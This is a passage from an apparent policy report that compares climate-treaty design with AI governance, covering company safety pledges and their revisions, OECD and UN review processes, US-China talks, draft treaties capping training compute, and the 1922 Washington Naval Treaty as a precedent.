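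Some governments do ask for these calculations. Hooijschuur, den Elzen and colleagues (2026) wrote the PBL assessment under contract to the European Commission. The EU's scientific advisers used fair shares in 2023, when they recommended a target for 2040. They found that under some principles the EU had already used up its share, and that no feasible domestic cuts would fully meet the fair-share estimates. They therefore recommended going close to the limit of what they thought feasible, a cut of 90% to 95% from 1990 levels, and giving more help for cuts abroad. The EU chose 90%, and will allow foreign credits to cover up to five percentage points of it.

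## AI pledges by companies and governments, and how they have been reviewed

AI companies have made safety pledges since 2023, but mostly outside researchers review them. Twenty companies promised to publish a safety framework at or after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and 12 have published one. These frameworks give companies a lot of discretion. One researcher traced changes to them and found that most weakened or removed a commitment. Governments have pledged even less. The United States and China are discussing AI risks, but no government has promised a numerical limit on its own frontier AI.

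### Four rounds of company pledges

| Pledge | Who made it | What they promised | Who reviews it | Penalty for failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House, 2023 | 16 companies | To test and secure their models and report on them | No official reviewer | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | 20 companies | To set risk thresholds, and to stop if they can't stay below them | No official reviewer | None in the pledge itself |
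| Hiroshima reports, from 2025 | 25 reports in the first round | To report each year on how they follow a G7 code of conduct | The OECD publishes and summarizes the reports | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Leading global and Indian AI companies | To study how people use AI and test it in more languages | No official reviewer | None |

The Seoul pledge, known as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, is the closest to a limit. Sixteen companies signed it in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each was to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to state the thresholds at which the company itself would consider a risk intolerable. A threshold usually describes something a model can do, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system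 at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

A company or government that makes an AI pledge decides how demanding it is, as a country does with its Paris climate pledge. But a country's emissions can be compared with its target in tonnes, and technical experts examine its reports, whereas an AI company sets its own threshold, designs the test and interprets the result.

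At Seoul, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These could have become a uniform limit, but companies still use their own thresholds. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that METR, a research group that tests AI models, found no common threshold for a dangerous capability in the companies' policies.

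### Who published a framework, and what the frameworks contain

According to *Frontier Safety Policies*, eight of the 20 signatories had published nothing by late 2025. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, names only six: the three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI), Inflection, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The other two are probably IBM and Samsung, which Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists among the first signatories but which do not appear in SaferAI's lists. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, never signed.

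The 60% publication rate is close to the share of countries that have submitted their latest Paris pledges, which is two-thirds. In both cases, there was no penalty for missing the deadline.

SaferAI's researchers also scored what the 12 published frameworks promised, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A framework earned less for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

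These figures rate what companies promised in their published frameworks, not whether they kept those promises. A company could score 18% and still do everything it promised, or have better safeguards than it describes in public. Stelling and colleagues also chose a deliberately demanding standard, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. The study's most useful comparison is between companies. A framework that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the immaturity of the field cannot fully explain the weak promises.

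The weakest provisions were often those outsiders would need to hold a company to its pledges. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most also kept discretion over major decisions such as pausing development.

### Whether companies kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept their 2023 pledges. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its systems. A company earned a point on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough proof.

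The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements secret, and they had never promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments. The 53% average therefore reflects how much outsiders can check more than how many promises companies broke. The White House created no procedure for monitoring the pledges, so the researchers had no official record to consult.

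A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed a company's behavior either. OpenAI had outside experts try to make GPT-4 misbehave before releasing it in March 2023, and didn't pledge to do this kind of testing until July. Economists who try to measure Kyoto's effect also have trouble separating what it caused from what countries would have done anyway.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a clearer case of failure. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without reporting the test results, although its framework committed it to share them, as Stelling and colleagues report. A draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking, and the final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but a company that sets its own thresholds can also delete them, and no official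 body reviews the decision.

California can now fine a large AI developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The rule makes a self-set pledge enforceable, but a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. Bodansky warned that making climate commitments binding could likewise lead governments to promise less. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

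### How companies revise their pledges

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks, tracing 710 commitments across 12 revisions. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Some of these changes may have been sensible, because early thresholds were often vague or hard to test. But outsiders can judge that only if they know what changed and why.

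Zhu therefore also checked whether companies disclosed each change in their own explanations. In revisions that came with some explanation, companies clearly identified about 36% of material changes, partly identified 34% and left out 30%. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened or removed commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Four revisions by xAI came with no explanation.

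The exact percentages may be inaccurate. A Claude model made by Anthropic, whose own policy was among those coded, did the first round of coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. But weakenings made up three-quarters of the changes, so the coding errors would have to be large for weakenings to be a minority.

Competition is a likely cause, since a company that spends less on safety can undercut one that spends more. Some frameworks also measure a model's risk relative to rival models. Suppose a competitor releases a model that helps people break into computer networks. By this measure, a second model with the same ability adds little risk, so its developer can release it with weaker safeguards. A third developer can then cite both models to justify doing the same. Standards could fall across the industry even if every company followed its own framework.

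### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic had made one of the firmest pledges. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it published version 3.0, which dropped the unilateral commitments to pause. Zhu classifies this change as an announced removal. Anthropic is the only developer in the study that publishes a marked-up comparison alongside each new version of its policy.

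Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It added that some of the protections its earlier policy required for more capable models might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

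Anthropic's critics say it abandoned a promise when keeping it became inconvenient. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers, more than 1,000 within a week, accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the February decision.

Anthropic's reasoning resembles that of Japan and Canada, which refused new Kyoto targets because the largest emitters had none. It may be stronger for AI, because a pause by one company could let a rival take the lead, while each tonne of carbon dioxide that a country avoids emitting still reduces warming. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and a promise to pause is worth little if it lapses once pausing becomes expensive. The company also has a commercial interest in believing that the world is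 safer with it among the leading AI developers.

Anthropic also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed its own threshold, and the revision is in tension with that promise. Whether the company has broken the promise depends partly on how it defines its thresholds, and no one has the authority to decide.

### The Hiroshima reports

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs the closest thing to an official review. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct with 11 recommended actions for AI developers, through the Hiroshima AI Process. They later asked the OECD for a way to monitor how companies applied the code.

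Since February 2025, organizations have been able to answer a standard set of questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes their answers. Participants must report at least once a year and attest to the accuracy of their own answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD lists participants on its website but does not treat the listing as an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

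The first round produced 25 reports. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) summarized 20 of them for the OECD. Most reports described risk management in general terms with few numbers, and they were harder to compare because companies were free to choose how they answered, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a research group at a Mexican university. Climate pledges are hard to compare for the same reason.

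In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version aimed partly at smaller firms, and says more than 50 companies have pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026). This should increase participation, but it will do less to reveal whether the largest developers are keeping their promises, because companies still report on their own conduct. The G7's leaders also seem to have lost some interest in the process. The texts from their June 2026 summit in Évian did not mention it (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

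### From Seoul to New Delhi

The AI summits have moved away from risk thresholds since Seoul. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments issued a declaration on open, inclusive and sustainable AI that set none. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. China signed, although it had stayed out of the Seoul declaration, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. For companies, the Paris summit mattered mainly as the deadline for their Seoul frameworks.

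The New Delhi summit in February 2026 drew much wider support. The EU and 89 countries, including all the G7 members, endorsed its declaration, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The declaration contains voluntary principles on matters such as access to AI, skills and economic growth.

In New Delhi, AI companies made a separate pledge to help governments understand how people use AI, for example to guide policy on jobs, and to test models in more languages and local settings, as ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) reported. Better testing in Hindi or Tamil could expose safety problems that English tests miss. But a company can keep both promises without delaying or restricting any model. Companies committed to less on severe risks in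 New Delhi than in Seoul, although more governments took part.

### The UN Dialogue and Scientific Panel

The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, with a three-year mandate, and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The meeting ended with a summary by the two co-chairs, and governments made no national pledges there for others to review. So far the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

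In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put building AI capacity first, while most others put safety first. Many governments evidently worry more about being left behind than about a lack of limits. The United States had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralized international control of AI. In Geneva, its representative emphasized adoption and economic growth.

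The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies the Dialogue with evidence, much as the UN's climate panel does for climate talks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel. In its first report, the panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence.

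China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. No Western country took part. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a Brookings discussion that month thought the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments.

### The US-China talks

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. They met again in Washington in September, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel could help after an accident or a cyberattack, but it does not restrict what either country builds. On regulating advanced AI, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit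 Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

Trump and Xi differed publicly again on November 19, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global regulation that he said could stifle AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on preventing safety risks. In China's official account, Trump also called for cooperation, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

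Xi has asked for shared rules and technical standards but has not publicly offered a limit on Chinese developers, so his position has required little of China so far. China supported climate action for years in much the same way, while it resisted any binding cap on its own emissions. Xi's position is therefore not enough to conclude that China wants a limit on AI and the United States does not.

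Trump and Xi came closest to a mutual promise on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He first spoke of "any military decisions", but then of "major" military actions and operations, which would leave out a great deal. Neither version limits how capable an AI model may be, and an outside inspector would find it hard to tell whether a human had made a decision or merely approved it. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

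### No government has pledged a number

As of early December 2026, no government has pledged a quantified limit on its own frontier AI, such as a maximum size for training runs or a ceiling on its stock of advanced chips. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but developers may exceed that amount. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the US government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rules out any requirement for a license or prior approval, so the government cannot use those 30 days to block a model.

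The United States has been much more willing to limit China's AI than its own. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, its Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, and that American AI companies needed to keep their lead.

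## How draft treaties would set and share limits on AI

Most of the AI treaties that researchers have drafted would put the same ceiling on every training run, wherever it takes place. They have no formula for national shares, because they set no total to divide, and they don't let governments choose their own limits. They resemble the rules for oil tankers more than Kyoto or Paris. A common ceiling spares governments a fight over shares, but it would burden leading countries and latecomers differently. The most detailed draft also gives the United States and China powers that no other country would have.

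### What the drafts would limit

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulating those above 10^21. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so read literally, it would have required countries to shut down existing models above the 10^24 limit. The treaty would also ban human-level AI, however little compute it takes. Governments would report their own large stocks of chips.

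Two years later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The 10^24 ceiling is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025, and it is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act adds extra duties.

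Inspectors can't enforce such a ceiling unless they know where the chips are, so the MIRI draft requires countries to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. In practice, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate they would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone with a small unmonitored cluster could break the ban, but only very slowly.

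Other proposals have similar ceilings. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a critical size. The website Keep the Future Human calls for a hard cap on the computation that goes into a model and a limit on the rate of computation.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under the treaty, public AI safety institutes would examine each model above a compute threshold during its development, and governments would have to pause any model whose risk the institutes found unacceptable. Developers might also have to argue that their own models were safe. This resembles pledge-and-review, except that the reviewers could stop a project. The institutes would choose the threshold, but the proposal doesn't explain how they would settle a disagreement, and China had no official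 national institute when the proposal was published.

Only one of these proposals is built around an overall cap. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website, Christoph proposes a system like the EU's carbon market. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period and auction tradable permits to developers. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute.

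Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits, and a careful developer needs 0.8 permits per unit of compute while a careless one needs 1.5. For a run of 20 units, the careful developer would need 16 permits and the careless one 30. Because the cap would apply to compute adjusted for risk, the actual amount could exceed 100 units. If every developer qualified for the lower rate, the permits would allow 125.

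In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement with a ceiling like MIRI's, and asks when governments should raise it.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who sets the number | National shares | Who verifies | How the limit changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti | Each AI system, at 10^24 FLOP | The treaty's parties | None | Governments report their own chips; later an agency | Yearly conference in Geneva; later the agency |
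| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Each model above a threshold, if too risky | AI safety institutes | None | Institutes audit models; inspectors check chips | Institutes revise the threshold |
| Scher and colleagues | Each training run, at 10^24 FLOP | The treaty's parties | None | A technical body, and the US and China separately | Technical body proposes; the US and China can each veto |
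| Finke | Each training run, at an unstated level | Left open | None | Left open | A new body proposes conditions; the parties must agree |
| Christoph | Total compute for high-stakes runs | A regulator | None; developers buy permits | Independent evaluators and random audits | Regulator caps each period |

### Why the drafts don't divide a total

The drafters mostly fear a single very dangerous model. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of even one superintelligence to a mass nuclear exchange. If they are right, a cap on the world's total compute would not be a suitable safeguard, because one developer could use the whole allowance for one enormous training run. Christoph's permits have this weakness unless the regulator also limits individual runs.

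A single ceiling also has the bargaining advantage that Weitzman claimed for a common carbon price, because a government that argues for a higher ceiling is arguing to raise it for its rivals too. This is less of a deterrent for a country that is far ahead. If only American companies could afford a training run of 10^27 FLOP, raising the ceiling from 10^26 to 10^27 would help only the United States.

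Governments would still have to agree on how high to set the limit, and even people who want a treaty disagree widely about where controls should start. The proposals that *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviewed would begin regulating models at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

Limits on chip production could also bring back the problem of shares. The MIRI draft lets the United States and China limit the world's annual production of AI chips, so that no country can stockpile them and then leave the treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found production caps in only two. The MIRI draft has no rule for who gets the limited supply. It approves sales among members by default, so most chips would probably go to the highest bidders. Poorer governments would then have good reason to demand quotas.

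Permits also require governments to decide on shares. They must divide the cap if each country has its own regulator, or the revenue if one regulator sells permits to the whole world. The draft treaties fit neither allocation formulas nor self-set pledges, mainly because they limit each training run rather than the total.

### Leaders and latecomers under the same ceiling

A ceiling below the current frontier would make the leaders stop some of what they already do. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which is why they want both countries bound. A country with no large AI developer would give up nothing at first, but it would lose the chance to catch up later by training a larger model.

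The same ceiling would also protect much of the leaders' advantage. Under the MIRI draft, countries may keep running models they trained before the agreement. A company that had used 10^26 FLOP could keep its model, while a newcomer could use only a hundredth as much compute to build a rival. This is a kind of grandfathering, though its effect is softened because anyone can download published models. Owners would also keep their chips, so the United States would keep its large lead in computing power.

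Decision-making is more obviously unequal. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the MIRI draft's Executive Council, and each could veto any lasting change to the ceiling. Other treaty members could recommend amendments, but only the council could adopt them. A laboratory in India or France that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

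Surprise inspections would also need the council's consensus, so either power could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence agencies to make up for this. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting "underlying geopolitical realities", and they are probably right that no agreement would work without both countries. But many delegates in Copenhagen resented such an arrangement even when they only had to make pledges.

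### What the drafts offer other countries

The MIRI draft's main inducement to join is access to chips. Members' purchases would be presumed approved, while sellers would normally have to refuse non-members. Members could also use existing AI for permitted purposes, but the draft gives them no right of access to a model trained in another country unless its owner agrees. Members couldn't easily build their own chip industries either, because transfers of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China.

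This draft describes penalties in much more detail than benefits. A country that stayed out and tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

The other proposals offer less that a government could count on, and little to governments whose priority is building AI capacity. Miotti has one sentence committing the parties to work in good faith toward distributing AI's benefits globally. *International Agreements on AI Safety* calls benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives, but its list of treaty provisions includes neither. Christoph suggests spending permit revenue on computing infrastructure and auditors in countries that lack them, but proposes no amounts or rule for sharing the money.

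Access to existing models may also become harder to promise. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, would let countries keep running current models because he thinks they are not catastrophically dangerous. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help develop a harmful successor. Once such models exist, inspectors would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it. Access to those models would then be both the most valuable thing a treaty could offer latecomers and what its drafters most wanted to restrict.

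### How the ceiling would have to change

A fixed ceiling on training compute allows more capable models every year, because developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. To hold capability steady, governments would have to lower the ceiling at the same rate. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years at the slowest estimated rate, or in just over one year at the fastest. By then, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could in a week train a model as capable as those the original ceiling ruled out.

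This is why the MIRI draft also bans research that would make AI more capable in general. The ban is much more intrusive than a limit on data centers, and harder to check. The draft proposes interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

Falling compute requirements also make cheating easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could keep controlling the chips they know about, but would eventually fail to find hidden ones. Satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones.

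Chips that record their own use could help verify compliance with a treaty. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the devices a treaty would need most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Until then, verification would depend heavily on human inspection, and the United States and China would have to admit each other's inspectors.

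Governments would also need a way to raise the ceiling if AI became safer. Finke looked at eight earlier treaty arrangements, including Paris, and found that none set conditions for ending once it had done its job. He suggests a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These would need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country that wanted to resume training would therefore have a reason to reject every condition and wait. Scher and colleagues avoid that problem by setting no end date, and they think the halt might have to last decades.

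The two drafts also differ on how quickly a country could leave. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest-built frontier data center so far took that long to build, and members might need to respond to an outsider that was catching up. A short notice period makes joining safer, but it also makes the other members' promises less reliable.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments have agreed to fixed national shares of a strategic technology before. In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. It set these long-term totals:

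| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Relative to the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the conference in November 1921 by naming ships that the three largest navies should scrap. He wanted to base each navy's share on its existing strength, an approach known as grandfathering. Britain accepted equality with the United States. Japan asked for 70% of the American total, and its experts disputed how Hughes had counted unfinished ships.

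The difference between 60% and 70% mattered because Japanese planners assumed that an attacking fleet had to be about 50% larger than the defender's. The American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's at a ratio of 10 to 7, and 67% larger at 10 to 6.

American codebreakers learned from Tokyo's telegrams that the Japanese delegates could settle for 60%, so Hughes held out. Japan accepted after the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. It also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. France had asked for 350,000 tons and accepted half of that, but it refused to apply the same ratio to smaller warships. The negotiators started from existing strength but needed concessions on other matters to reach a deal.

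The treaty also set uniform limits. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and no new cruiser could exceed 10,000. Governments set no national totals for cruisers, so navies competed to build many of them at the maximum size. In London in 1930, governments had to negotiate national shares of cruisers too. A ceiling on the size of training runs could have a similar effect, since countries could still compete to own the most chips or to train the most models just below the ceiling.

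Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, had opposed it in Washington, and he led the resistance when Japan accepted a ratio of about 60% for heavy cruisers in 1930. An ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi that November, and Hamaguchi died of his wounds the next year. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended in December 1936.

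Japan had other reasons too. It had invaded Manchuria in 1931, and its military wanted to act freely in Asia. But the ratio gave the treaty's opponents a simple grievance, because it explicitly ranked their country below two others. A share based on strength in 1921 also looked less reasonable to them as Japan grew more powerful. Fixed shares of AI chips would probably become outdated faster.

Finke considers the treaty a relative success, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for setting limits below what countries already have. It held back a race in battleships for more than a decade. But compliance was easier to check than it would be with AI, because a battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide.

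Before leaving, Japan proposed replacing the ratios with the same limit on total tonnage for every navy. The United States and Britain refused, since they had to defend several oceans and equal fleets would have left Japan dominant in its own region. The United States would give up less under a common ceiling on training runs than under Japan's proposal, because Americans could still own more chips than anyone else.

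## Which climate findings carry over to AI

The climate record is a better guide to how governments behave than to what kind of limit would work for AI. Self-set pledges brought nearly every country into the Paris Agreement, but broad participation matters less for frontier AI because so few countries can build it. AI also changes much faster than the climate, and restraint could weaken a country's military position as well as its economy. Most of these differences favor a uniform limit negotiated by the leading countries, though some also make such a limit harder to reach.

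### The case for an AI Paris Agreement

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* bases its main argument on participation. Kyoto's negotiated targets probably kept some large emitters out, while the Paris Agreement probably drew in more countries by letting them set their own targets. A strict AI treaty could fail as Kyoto did if the countries that contribute most to the risk refused to sign. Even a weak agreement would show that rivals can still negotiate and give them a place to agree on more later. The article acknowledges that Paris lets governments promise little and free ride, and that the United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on emissions.

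Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes a tougher arrangement in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026). She likes the Paris mix of voluntary commitments, mutual pressure and regular updates because AI is advancing faster than laws and institutions can adapt. But she thinks the United States and China trust each other too little to rely on promises, so she would add independent testing of dangerous systems, mandatory incident reporting, and political bodies that could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments.

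The Paris Agreement has no penalties for a weak or broken pledge, so Palacio's plan draws at least as much on nuclear arms control as on climate diplomacy. The plan addresses the common complaint that Paris lacks enforcement, but it would be much harder to join, and ease of joining is Paris's main advantage.

A more modest idea is to copy the UN's scientific panel on climate change, which *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats as a blueprint. The UN has already set up a similar panel for AI. That panel's reports could inform any kind of agreement, so copying the climate panel doesn't help governments choose between formulas, pledges and common rules.

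### Warnings from climate diplomacy

Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. Governments needed 21 annual climate conferences to reach an agreement with non-binding targets, and he doubts they will have that long to act on AI. He wants them to start drafting binding agreements now, so that a text is ready if severe risks become concrete. He argues that uncertainty does not justify waiting, because governments began negotiating binding climate targets in 1995, before scientists had reached a strong consensus on the human role in warming.

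Perlo says that many countries missed their Kyoto targets, but the final accounts do not support this. His criticism that Kyoto's negotiators misjudged what American politicians would ratify is better supported. But it also raises a problem for his own proposal, because a binding AI treaty would normally need the US Senate's consent too.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change, argues that campaigners were mostly wrong about China. They had good reason to call it an obstacle when it refused binding targets and contributed to the failure at Copenhagen, but it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. The essay advises against writing off a country early. This is sensible, but China had an industrial reason to change course on energy because it could sell solar panels, and AI restraint offers no comparable export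 industry.

Some people hope that a serious AI accident would make governments cooperate. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* notes that governments negotiated the International Atomic Energy Agency while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still felt. It suggests that, without different incentives, meaningful AI rules may have to wait for a crisis. *Notes from the other existential risk* is more pessimistic, because neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to change on the scale of the problem. Alarming news did help protect the ozone layer. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. By then they had a draft to work from and the prospect of substitutes, which partly supports Perlo's wish to have a text ready.

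### Whether one country can cause the harm

Climate damage adds up across countries. If nine of ten equal emitters halve their emissions and the tenth does nothing, the total still falls by 45%.

Whether a partial AI agreement would help as much depends on how dangerous each unrestrained project is. Suppose ten AI projects each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a limit removes the risk from any project that follows it. Without limits, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. If nine projects comply, it falls to 2%. If each project's chance is instead 90%, catastrophe is almost certain without limits and still 90% likely when nine of the ten comply.

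The strictest draft AI treaties are meant to prevent something like the second case. Anyone who fears that case should prefer a uniform limit on every country capable of such a project, because a strict pledge in one country can't make up for a lax one in another. An allocation formula is a poor fit for the same case because it limits only the total. Someone who thinks the first case is closer to the truth has more reason to accept uneven pledges from whoever is willing. There is also more reason to accept them for everyday harms such as AI-assisted fraud, because those harms add up.

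### How many countries have to agree

*Notes from the other existential risk* estimates that AI has a handful of leading companies and "a dozen or two states that matter", while climate change has billions of emitters. Even fewer states can train the most capable models. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN's AI panel. A few others matter because of what they supply. For example, Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes machines that are essential to chip factories.

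In Harstad's bargaining model, pledges have an advantage only because they attract more members. With so few countries involved, they lose that advantage, which favors limits that governments negotiate jointly.

The number of countries able to train dangerous models may not stay small. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, a research group on AI governance, who argue that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They want societies to also prepare for the harms. If dozens of countries could train dangerous models, broad participation would matter as much as it does for the climate. But pledges would be a good way to get that participation only if one lax country couldn't cause the catastrophe alone.

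### What other countries can check

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that physical assets are far easier to govern than ideas or software. An international regime like the nuclear one might therefore suit AI if dangerous AI needs a lot of resources and depends on equipment that others can monitor.

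Advanced chips meet that description better than algorithms do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners would record every chip, its location and any sale. Such a registry would help inspectors check a ceiling on training runs. It would also help them check national chip quotas, which would make an allocation formula more practical too.

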